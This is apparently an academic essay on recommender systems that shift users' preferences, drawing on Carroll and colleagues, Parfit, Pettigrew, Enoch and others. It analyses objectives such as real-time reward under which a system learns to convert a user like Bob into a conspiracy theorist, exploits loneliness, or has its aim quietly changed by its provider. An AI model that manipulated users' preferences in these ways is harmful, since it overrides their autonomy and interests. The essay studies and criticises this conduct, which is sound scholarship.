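A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Judging a policy with respect to one state means using the person's preferences in that state to evaluate every step, including steps at which the person is in a different state. If Ruth would want the same feed in every state she could reach, her case would not be ambiguous.

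The main example is Bob, who starts out rejecting conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook.

| | Value of showing conspiracy content | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original outlook | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's outlook once drawn in | 100 | −100 |

Bob originally wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he becomes one, he wants the system always to show it. The total scores over ten steps depend on whether they are calculated using his original preferences or his later ones.

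| Scored by | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's outlook at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = **800** | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Bob's original outlook throughout | −1,000 | **100** |
| Bob's drawn-in outlook throughout | **1,000** | −1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues use the term "real-time reward" for scoring each step by Bob's outlook at the time. This objective favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist, even though it sounds like what the hopeful argument means by keeping up with a person. Bob objects once, then approves nine times. Changing him scores lower than leaving him as he is over two steps (0 against 20), but higher over three (100 against 30). Recommenders that learn to maximise long-term engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's state when she clicks.

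The same problem can arise with numbers other than Bob's. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that if the average real-time reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial outlook protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the same rule favours showing him conspiracy content indefinitely. If he lost interest, the system would draw him back in, even though he would object at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Regularly updating the system may not help, because while Bob is still drawn in he will ask for more conspiracy content.

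An initial preference can even lead a system to change the person who holds it. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he never gets started. An AI assistant that serves this ambition would push him into writing poetry. He would then dislike the life and rate each step of it at −10, but the assistant would keep him writing.

### Could better numbers settle it?

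A defender of real-time reward can argue that, if the numbers are right, the system should convert Bob because 800 is better than 100. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes his satisfaction at different times can be added up, and that 100 means as much after Bob is drawn in as it did before. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

Perhaps Bob's original objection should be larger, since it concerns everything that follows. An objection of more than 800 would be enough to stop the conversion over ten steps. But drawn-in Bob could then raise his ratings too, and both numbers could keep rising with no natural stopping point.

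Another suggestion is to write a single reward function that takes Bob's cognitive state as an input. This is the same as real-time reward if the function uses his state at each step; otherwise, the designer has to choose how to use his states.

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exercise energises her, and she then rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she would be tired. Many people who think a system should leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, but a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

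So the difference must lie in something the numbers don't measure, such as how each change comes about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgements shift over time, and separates legitimate changes that an AI should follow from illegitimate ones it might ignore. For instance, the AI might follow a change that comes from careful thought but not one that comes from skipping some of the information. Telling them apart requires knowing the mechanism behind the change.

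One could object that a complete record of Bob's and Diana's preferences would contain whatever makes their cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on incomplete descriptions, but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant through ratings. A more complete record also would not help until someone decided which of the extra facts matter.

### Eight possible objectives

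Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Which judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's judgement at each step | Draws Bob in |
| Final | The judgement the person ends up with | Draws Bob in even if there is only one step |
| Initial | The judgement the person starts with | Keeps Bob drawn in if he starts that way, and pushes Derek into poetry |
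| Natural shifts | The judgements the person would have had without the system | Pushes Derek into poetry, and does not aim to improve on how people would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time | The judgement at each step, but the system must leave the person's development unchanged | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic | The current judgement, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait |
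| Privileged | One judgement that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could reach | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

The final objective gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because it ignores everything they thought beforehand. The natural-shifts objective, which resembles the earlier safe-baseline method, fails for Derek because he would keep wanting to be a poet if left to himself.

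Clickbait shows why a short horizon isn't automatically safe. It gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less, and a system that optimizes only for the next click doesn't account for that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

ParetoUD, one of two objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence only if it is "unambiguously desirable". Every version of the person must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. Suppose Ruth as she is now rates a year without jazz at 50 and a year that would turn her into a jazz fan at 52, while Ruth as a fan would rate them at 20 and 90. Both versions prefer the jazz year, so the app may introduce jazz. If Ruth's present rating of the jazz year were 49, the app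 couldn't introduce it, even though she would rate that year 70 points higher than the other once she was a fan.

For Bob and Diana, doing nothing is the only option that passes the test. This protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing a system can do is unambiguously good, people should ask whether to build it at all.

### The poet, the parent and the weighted average

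Derek's story comes from Parfit (1984), who asks in *Reasons and Persons* whether it is rational to ignore one's past desires. From the age of 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he never decided that poetry mattered less. If all the desires of a lifetime count equally, he has a strong reason to write poems now, even though he doesn't want to. Parfit expects most readers to find this hard to believe. But anyone who dismisses past desires because they are past needs another argument for giving future desires, which aren't present either, as much weight as present ones.

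Parf​it also distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if she still feels like swimming then. Ruth's wish for a bread lesson this evening is probably of that kind, so the app can drop it once she loses interest. Her wish not to become a gossip fan can't be conditional in this way, because it is about a time when she would no longer have it. An app that always follows her latest preference would drop both wishes once she no longer had them.

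Other desires rest on judgements about what is worth wanting. Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values spontaneity and frequent risks but predicts that in twenty years he will value security and status. Parfit argues that if the man considers those future values worthless, it would be irrational for him to give them equal weight now. By this reasoning, Bob should resist becoming a conspiracy theorist. However, the argument is based on the values a person holds at the time, so Bob could use it just as well to defend his new outlook once he became one. It doesn't settle which Bob a system should serve when it could produce either.

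The philosopher L. A. Paul studies what she calls transformative experiences, which change a person's core values. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a man deciding whether to adopt a child. He now prefers his life with close friends and volunteer work at an evening club. If he adopted, he would come to love the child and prefer life as a parent. Under standard decision theory, he should choose the option he most prefers, but the theory doesn't specify whether to use the preferences he has now or those he would have after adopting.

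Some philosophers and economists reply that such changes are only on the surface. Someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along. A recommender could then keep serving that constant preference. Pettigrew finds this convincing for the rollercoaster but can't see what constant preference would explain the change in a new parent.

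A feed seldom changes someone as suddenly as having a child does. Pettigrew gives a closer parallel, a person who values independence and joins the police knowing that recruits usually become more conformist. This change is gradual and comes from being surrounded by other people's values.

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they changed doesn't solve the problem. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would approve of it on reflection. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) describes an objection from Paul and Sunstein. Suppose a government nudges a contentedly childless man into adopting, and he comes to adore the child. He is now glad of the nudge, but only because it changed his values. A feed that turned Ruth into a gossip fan would pass the same test. Designers could require approval both before and after the change, but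 Pettigrew argues that this still gives the wrong answer in some cases. It would also stop a feed from getting Ruth into jazz because she is indifferent to it now, even if she would go on to enjoy it for the rest of her life.

*Choosing for changing selves* proposes treating a person as a group of selves who exist at different times, and choosing by a weighted average of their values. Under this proposal, only the selves who would exist in a given future count in rating it.

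Applied to Bob, the proposal gives a definite answer once someone has set the weights. His original self rates ten steps of conspiracy content at −1,000, and the drawn-in self who would result rates them at 1,000. If the original self has weight w, the average is

−1,000w + 1,000(1 − w) = 1,000 − 2,000w

If the system leaves Bob alone, he keeps his original outlook and rates the outcome at 100 at every step. The system should therefore leave him alone if w, the weight on his original outlook, is more than 0.45. Giving the two outlooks equal weight meets that condition, since changing him would then average 0. But giving each of the ten steps equal weight favors changing him, because he would hold his original outlook at only one step and the average would be 800.

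The same threshold applies to Diana, so any weight large enough to protect Bob also leaves her on the couch. A designer who wants to treat them differently has to give their present selves different weights and justify the difference. Pettigrew leaves open whether the present self deserves extra weight and whether past selves must have any weight at all.

### Asking people how they want to change

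Ruth may have views about her own development that could guide the app. Ashton and Franklin object to penalising every unusual shift in preferences because people welcome some of these shifts. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would benefit from a recommender that gradually led him to like them.

Ashton and Franklin distinguish preferences about what one will prefer in future, such as wanting to like mushrooms, from preferences about what causes the change. Ruth might be happy to grow fond of jazz by exploring it, but not through a scheme to keep her on the app. They propose that a recommender that can predict how an item would change a user should ask for the user's consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

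People's opinions about how they might change provide information that the reward numbers lack. If Diana, when tired, wants to become someone who enjoys exercise, while Bob is appalled at the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist, a system could nudge her and leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues agree that it may be useful to let people rate changes in their own preferences, which their model doesn't do directly.

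However, one more gossip clip hardly changes Ruth, so the app would have to ask about the combined effect of several months of clips, which is hard to predict. Her answer could also change. Ashton and Franklin think preferences about preferences are usually more stable than ordinary ones, but admit that a recommender could manipulate them first and then obtain consent. Pettigrew sees the same difficulty without any manipulation. Before adopting, the man prefers to be someone who values his friends and his club, but as a parent he prefers to be someone who values his child above them. His preferences about his preferences have changed too, so we would still have to choose which of them to consult.

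If the app asked Ruth early and treated her answer as binding, it couldn't change the answer in its own favor. But a binding answer, like a permanent ban on gossip, could remain in force after her reasons for it no longer applied.

### Limiting how far a system can move people

Designers could instead limit the amount of influence without deciding which self is right. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard some influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself. They criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes and would probably often be the recommendation. Their alternative compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, a system must satisfy

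Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B is a total budget for influence and δ is a limit for each step.

Suppose Ruth's liking for gossip would stay at 5 out of 10 under the baseline, and the app raises it to 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 over four weeks. The distances from the baseline are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which total 5. With a budget B of 6 and δ at 2, the app is within both limits. If her liking stays at 7 for a fifth week, the total rises to 7 and exceeds the budget. Any lasting change will eventually exceed the budget unless designers increase it for longer periods, so the rule would penalise a permanent love of jazz more than a brief craze for gossip.

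Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change. But the condition as written limits how far Ruth can be from the baseline at any moment, so the app could move her the full 2 points in the first week.

Tight limits would protect Bob from conversion and Ruth from a feed that remade her tastes, even if nobody could say which preferences were truly theirs. The same limits would also restrict Diana's trainer. Kanwal and Tran concede that what people would be like without intervention is an inadequate baseline when their existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, since helping them may require a large change.

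Kanwal and Tran therefore combine the limits with other conditions. One, reflective endorsement, is met if the person, judging by her final preferences, wouldn't want what happened to have gone differently. Once drawn in, Bob wouldn't want that, so this condition fails to protect him. Another requires that a system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This does protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, and it gives a reason to treat him differently from Diana, who needn't believe anything false to enjoy exercise. It wouldn't help Ruth if the gossip were accurate. They accept that their conditions express value judgements and that other choices are possible.

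### Acceptable help

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition of the best policy is definitive for a person whose preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other without such a definition. A friend can lend Ruth a jazz record without first proving that she would approve however her preferences change. People also vote, even though theorems show that no method of combining individual preferences can meet every reasonable requirement.

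By this standard, Ruth's app could occasionally suggest jazz, label the suggestion as something new, and stop if she turned it down. It could also avoid turning her into a gossip fan while she objected to becoming one. Neither decision requires a formula for weighing the preferences of every person she might become, and most people would probably accept both.

They would agree less about a feed that gradually made her more religious or more interested in politics. Friends influence each other in these ways too, but Ruth can see what a friend is doing and argue back. A friend also influences few people, while a platform applies its idea of acceptable influence to millions. Carroll and colleagues also point out that they assume designers care only about users' welfare, whereas companies build real systems under commercial pressures that often conflict with it.

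## Whether a perfectly accurate recommender would respect autonomy

Suppose the designers of Ruth's app have solved every problem discussed so far. They have settled what counts as her true preference and which of her changing preferences to serve, and the app's predictions are never wrong. Each evening it shows her the videos she would endorse watching if she thought it over, whether those are bread lessons, documentaries or gossip she will enjoy discussing with her sister. When she would rather sleep, it suggests stopping. She can scroll past any suggestion, and she never regrets the ones she follows.

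The last premise of the hopeful argument is that satisfying people's true preferences is all that autonomy requires of a recommender. If that is right, this app can't threaten Ruth's autonomy. If the app does threaten it, something other than inaccuracy must be the cause.

### What the app would do for her

Nobody can compare a billion videos, and *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* points out that people with limited attention may find it easier to choose in line with their goals when a recommender filters out irrelevant options. Ruth could spend the effort she saves on decisions that matter more to her. Making her choose everything herself wouldn't necessarily respect her more. Sunstein argues in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* (2017) that people often don't want to choose, and an institution that makes them choose overrides their wishes.

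The app would also help Ruth act on desires she endorses. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, makes a similar case for "choice engines", tools that ask people about their circumstances and preferences and then recommend what to choose. A car buyer might see options labelled Good, Better and Best. Sunstein thinks AI versions could make up for missing information and for biases such as neglecting the future. In a study he cites by Gillingham and others, car buyers weighed a dollar of future fuel costs the same as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. A choice engine could show them the full cost and still let them buy the car that uses more fuel.

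Sunstein also expects personalised help to do less harm than help that treats everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. People in one large sample would have paid about $1 on average to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. Ruth's app could instead suggest stopping at midnight only on nights when she would be glad of the reminder. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) holds that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity, though he wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

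People can also learn about themselves from a feed. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Brown thinks we learn who we are partly from other people's advice, and that a feed can help in a similar way by prompting a question. A viewing history may contain something our friends have missed.

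### Whose decision it is

Nudges change people's behaviour without removing any options. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) looks for what is wrong with even the best of them. He imagines someone who keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by bacon. A cafeteria owner, knowing that people tend to take food at eye level, puts the bacon lower down to help him. The customer can still easily take the bacon, so he keeps control over the decision, which Enoch calls sovereignty. He also eats in line with his deep commitments, which Enoch calls non-alienation.

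According to Enoch, he loses the connection between the two. He kept to his commitments partly because of where the owner put the bacon, not simply because the decision was his. Enoch compares him to an archer who shoots skilfully but hits the bullseye by a fluke, so the skill doesn't explain the hit.

Suppose that on Monday Ruth's app shows her a bread lesson and a gossip clip side by side. She remembers that she wants to bake at the weekend and picks the bread lesson. On Tuesday the app puts a bread lesson first because it predicts she will watch whatever comes first. She watches it and values it as much as Monday's. But unlike Monday's choice, Tuesday's can't be explained well without mentioning the ranking.

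Better predictions wouldn't restore the connection, since the cafeteria owner already knows exactly what his customer is committed to. They could even weaken it. Enoch holds that the stronger a nudge's effect, the less autonomous the choice. Suppose Ruth would pick the bread lesson on 50 evenings out of 100 if the videos were side by side, and on 95 if the app put it first. The ranking accounts for 45 of those 95 evenings. If a better model raised the figure to 99, Ruth would have four more evenings that she endorsed, all because of the ranking.

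The usual reply is that no display is neutral. Sunstein argues in *Nudging and Choice Architecture* that objecting to nudging as such is pointless, because even the weather nudges people. Some video has to come first in Ruth's feed, and even an alphabetical list would favour titles beginning with A. Enoch agrees that there is no neutral starting point, but he thinks intention matters. If the owner had put the bacon low for no particular reason, its position would often not be worth mentioning in explaining what the customer ate. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, compares Sunstein's view to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, even though many old cities grew gradually without a plan. The designers of Ruth's feed can't avoid influencing her, but they can choose between a layout that steers her and one that helps her compare her options.

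On Enoch's account, the owner's help reduces his customer's autonomy, which awkwardly suggests that the owner could do him a favour by putting the bacon at eye level and letting him resist it. Enoch answers that autonomy is usually a by-product of pursuing other things and a poor target in itself. He also denies that every nudge is wrong, since whether a nudge is wrong depends on what people owe each other. For example, a man who brings up a joint holiday only after a good dinner, when his partner is more likely to give in, may owe her a better discussion, but he wrongs nobody by keeping chocolate out of his own office.

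A stronger reply is that Ruth may have asked the app to choose for her. In a companion draft, Enoch says that letting someone else pick his retirement plan can express his autonomy, because all he wants is the right plan. With a romantic partner, it also matters who makes the choice. If Ruth just wants a pleasant half hour, she loses little by letting the app pick, though she would lose much more by letting it decide her religion. A feed is hard to classify because each video is trivial, but ten years of videos may affect what she believes and cares about.

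### Predictions based on other people

The basis of a prediction can matter even when the prediction is right. In *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, King (2019) imagines Celina, a student who has applied for a part-time job at her university. Her parents can't reach her before the deadline, so they choose a job selling university merchandise because they know she thrives on new experiences and dislikes having to be assertive. In another version, an administrator gives her the same job, which she would have chosen herself, because he assumes that a cheerful, attractive young woman will enjoy the attention.

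King calls an inference presumptuous if its main evidence is that a person shares some characteristic with others who want a certain thing. The administrator's inference is presumptuous, and so are predictions from collaborative filtering. King classifies predictions by both their basis and their accuracy, roughly as follows.

| Basis of the prediction | Wrong | More specific than what the person had in mind | Right |
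|---|---|---|---|
| People who resemble her | Mistakes her for a type | Pushes her towards what others choose | Fits her statistically |
| Knowledge of her in particular | Misreads her | Gives helpful advice | Understands her |

Making a prediction more accurate doesn't change what it is based on. King thinks a correct guess based on similar people is less objectionable than a wrong one, since accuracy has value too, but even a correct guess treats the person as an instance of a pattern.

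The middle column shows how such predictions could make people more alike. People often have only a general aim and will accept something specific that satisfies it. Suppose 100 people want relaxing music. If they explored on their own, 40 would settle on piano, 35 on jazz and 25 on folk. A recommender offers piano to all of them because it is the most popular. All 100 accept and enjoy it, so the system records 100 correct predictions and gets no signal that anything is wrong. King adds that people tend to stick with a specific aim once they have adopted it, so the recommendation can make the prediction true.

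A perfect recommender could do this too. On reflection, Ruth might endorse any of a thousand videos, and accuracy rules out only the others. If the app chose from the thousand those most popular with similar people, it would never make a mistake, but her tastes would gradually converge with those people's. King describes this mechanism but doesn't measure how strong it is on real platforms. In the Netflix experiment by Aridor and others, better recommendations shifted viewing away from the biggest hits, so they don't always concentrate attention on what is already popular. Designers could also choose at random among equally good videos, or rely on Ruth's own history, which King doesn't consider inherently presumptuous.

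Brown discusses a related argument by the philosopher Casey Doyle, who uses the example of Amazon's Halo, a wristband that estimated its wearer's emotions from her tone of voice. Doyle thinks the wearer shouldn't conclude that she is angry merely because the band indicates it. In his view, what she believes, wants and intends is up to her, and can't be settled by a generalisation about similar people. He compares relying on such a generalisation to a court judging a defendant by the record of people like him.

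Doyle's objection still applies to a perfectly accurate recommender. Suppose the app correctly predicts that Ruth will decide to give up baking in the spring. She still has to consider whether baking is worth her time. If she gives it up just because of the prediction, she has let the app's prediction replace a decision only she can make. This becomes more tempting as the predictions become more reliable.

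Brown replies that the argument applies only to people who defer without thinking, and Doyle accepts this limit. Netflix's recommendations led House to ask whether she was bisexual, but she answered the question herself. Ruth could treat suggestions in the same way, but she might misunderstand why she received them. Farah, for example, drew a false conclusion about herself when her feed filled with conservative posts because of her neighbourhood. She could have made the same mistake even if she had enjoyed every post.

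### Influence that people can't see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum are among the scholars who consider digital platforms manipulative. In Brown's summary, manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. The three scholars discuss a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". With that information, the company could show young people advertisements when they were most insecure.

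The perfect recommender doesn't steer Ruth towards anyone else's ends, so it falls outside that definition. It could still exploit her vulnerabilities without her knowledge. Suppose the app predicts that Ruth accepts suggestions most readily when she is lonely, and saves its documentaries for those evenings. She may be glad she watched them and still feel used when she finds out about the timing. More accurate predictions would help the app find those evenings. Designers could also use them to learn whether Ruth would mind the method, but only if they predicted her reaction to the method as well as to the videos.

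People influence each other in similar ways all the time. Enoch mentions a department head whose attractive slides help to persuade the dean, and finds it hard to imagine human life without such things. A friend may wait for a good moment to raise a painful subject with Ruth, and most people would call that tact. So it would be unreasonable to demand that a recommender have no unnoticed effect on anyone. But Ruth can talk with her friend and weigh what she says, whereas the app starts a well-timed video without any such discussion.

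Koralus adds that personalised influence is hard for a whole community to see. People can discuss and object to a warning that appears on every can of soda, but when each person gets a different prompt, they have no shared example to argue about. Better personalisation makes this worse because the prompts differ even more between people.

### Losing the habit of choosing

Cosmos Institute argues that the greatest danger of Sunstein's choice engines is that they work. It quotes John Stuart Mill's view that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who lets an engine choose her car may get a better car, but she doesn't practise weighing price against safety or working out what she wants. One such purchase hardly matters, but after ten years of them she might no longer have the judgement to choose well for herself, even though she could still opt out at any time.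 The more often the engine outperforms her, the more reason she has to defer to it and the less practice she gets, so greater accuracy would speed up the decline.

Cosmos Institute cites three studies from 2025 as early evidence. Bastani and others found that high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice assignments but 17 percent lower on exams they took without it. Becker and others found that experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI, although they thought it had made them faster. Fernandes and others found that people who knew more about AI were worse at judging their own performance when AI helped them.

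Of the three, only the results on students show what people could do once the help was gone, and they concern schoolwork. None of the studies tested whether people get worse at working out what they want. To test this, researchers could let one group choose its own videos for six months while another used a very good recommender, then remove the recommender and compare how satisfied each group was with its own choices.

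People give up many skills, such as long division, without becoming less autonomous. Someone who can't divide can still check one calculator against another. But Ruth needs her judgement to check the app. If she no longer had a view of her own about what makes an evening worthwhile, she would have nothing to compare the app's suggestions with.

Delegating small choices could also leave her more time to think about large ones, so she might get more of the practice that matters. Cosmos Institute predicts that people with strong habits of deliberation would use choice engines as tools, while others would let the engines judge for them, and that this gap would follow existing inequalities in parenting and education.

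### Who can change the aim

The provider of Ruth's app could change what it optimizes. In the example from the first section, lowering the weight on viewing time reversed the order of the bread lesson and the gossip clip, although the forecasts about Ruth stayed the same. She might never notice a smaller change. Suppose that, on reflection, she would rate two baking videos at 9.1 and 9.0. If the provider starts showing her the second because its maker has paid, she gets a video she would rate only 0.1 lower, with no sign that anything has changed. After years of excellent suggestions, she would also have little reason to check.

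Sunstein recognises this danger. He imagines choice engines that enrol employees in retirement plans with high fees because the provider profits from them. In *The autonomous choice architect*, Mills (2022) argues that people remain responsible for such influence even when autonomous systems design the choices. Koralus also worries that if many people rely on a system with one central set of criteria, outside companies have an incentive to exploit those criteria, as they already do with search rankings.

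Accurate predictions give no reason to assume that the provider will never change the recommender's aim. The provider could use Ruth's profile for another purpose, and the profile's accuracy would make the misuse more effective. One could object that a recommender whose aim changed would no longer be perfect, but excluding this case from the thought experiment assumes that the provider will never change the aim. Only something outside the profile, such as the law, competition or Ruth's own control of the system, could give her any assurance about next year.

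### What the app would need besides accuracy

Brown compares recommendations with a friend's advice. Suppose his partner asks whether to accept a new job. After fourteen years together, hearing him say "You should" is somewhat useful to her. His advice is more useful if he adds that she would make a great manager, because she can compare that with what she knows about herself. If he says the job would halve her commute, she may decide that this hardly matters.

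Ruth's app could give reasons too, for example that a lesson covers the problem she had with last week's loaf. If she weighs that reason and agrees, her own judgement helps explain her choice, which is what Enoch found missing. He sees no threat to autonomy in simply telling someone that a dish contains bacon. Explanations could also expose hidden influence and presumptuous guesses, but they would have to be specific. Brown points out that "users like you" could mean people who behave like the user or people who live nearby.

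Explanations also have limits. Enoch imagines an employer who gives staff good reasons to save for retirement, but uses a deep voice because people trust deep voices. The employer is partly persuading and partly nudging them. Brown acknowledges that engineers can't yet explain the most sophisticated recommenders. Some systems generate an explanation after the fact, which gives users little understanding of how the algorithm works.

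An explanation is of limited use if Ruth can't contest it. When she skips a video, she rejects that video but not the reason it was recommended. Farah would need a way to tell her feed to ignore where she lives, and the feed would have to follow her correction even if the model predicted that she would enjoy the posts. Brown suggests that platforms could tell users which groups they seem to resemble and ask whether they want more of what those groups like. Users could then confirm or reject a guess about their identity, which would meet much of King's objection and Doyle's.

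Accuracy and autonomy can conflict directly when a user refuses a suggestion. Enoch imagines that he is committed to a diet but is about to eat a dessert, and his son takes it away. His evening now fits his commitments better, but his son has overridden his decision. Suppose Ruth rejects the app's suggestion ten times a year, and on reflection she would have endorsed eight of those suggestions. An app designed only to satisfy her reflective preferences would make those eight hard to refuse. She would keep control if the app let her refuse them, but she would have eight worse evenings. If control over one's own choices is part of autonomy, the fourth premise of the hopeful argument is false.

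A defender could answer that Ruth probably wants to be able to refuse, so an app that satisfied all her true preferences would let her. This keeps the premise by widening "true preference" to include how the app treats her as well as what it shows her. But then better predictions about videos would not be enough, and the designers would also have to give her the ability to refuse.

Sunstein describes several degrees of pressure that a choice engine might apply. It could simply offer a menu, add extra clicks and "are you sure?" questions, or block some options. If users must be able to refuse easily, a video feed usually can't use the last two. Ruth also needs an alternative when she refuses, such as a search box or a list that the app hasn't ranked for her.

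The provider's power is a reason to let Ruth choose her recommender as well as her videos. Brown discusses Francis Fukuyama's proposal for "middleware", independent services that would rank a platform's posts by rules the user had picked. Koralus wants people to own their AI systems and choose among competing ones. If Ruth could take her profile elsewhere, a provider that changed the recommender's aim would risk losing her, provided somebody noticed. Choosing the recommender would also make its later influence on her more a matter of her own choice. Enoch thinks a customer gives up less autonomy if a sign at the cafeteria door announces the nudges and he decides to go in. Competition may not be enough, though. Koralus warns that systems trained on the same data can share weaknesses.

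None of these measures ensures that Ruth keeps practising her own judgement. Koralus would model AI systems on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students consider the important questions but accepts that they may reach a different conclusion. Ruth's app could ask what she hopes to get from the evening, or describe three videos it rates equally and leave the choice to her. She should be able to skip the question when she is tired, since forcing her to choose would override her wishes too. The app should also keep showing her some things she hasn't asked for, and explain why. Brown points out that if House had controlled everything in her feeds, she might never have come across the playlist that made her think about her sexuality.
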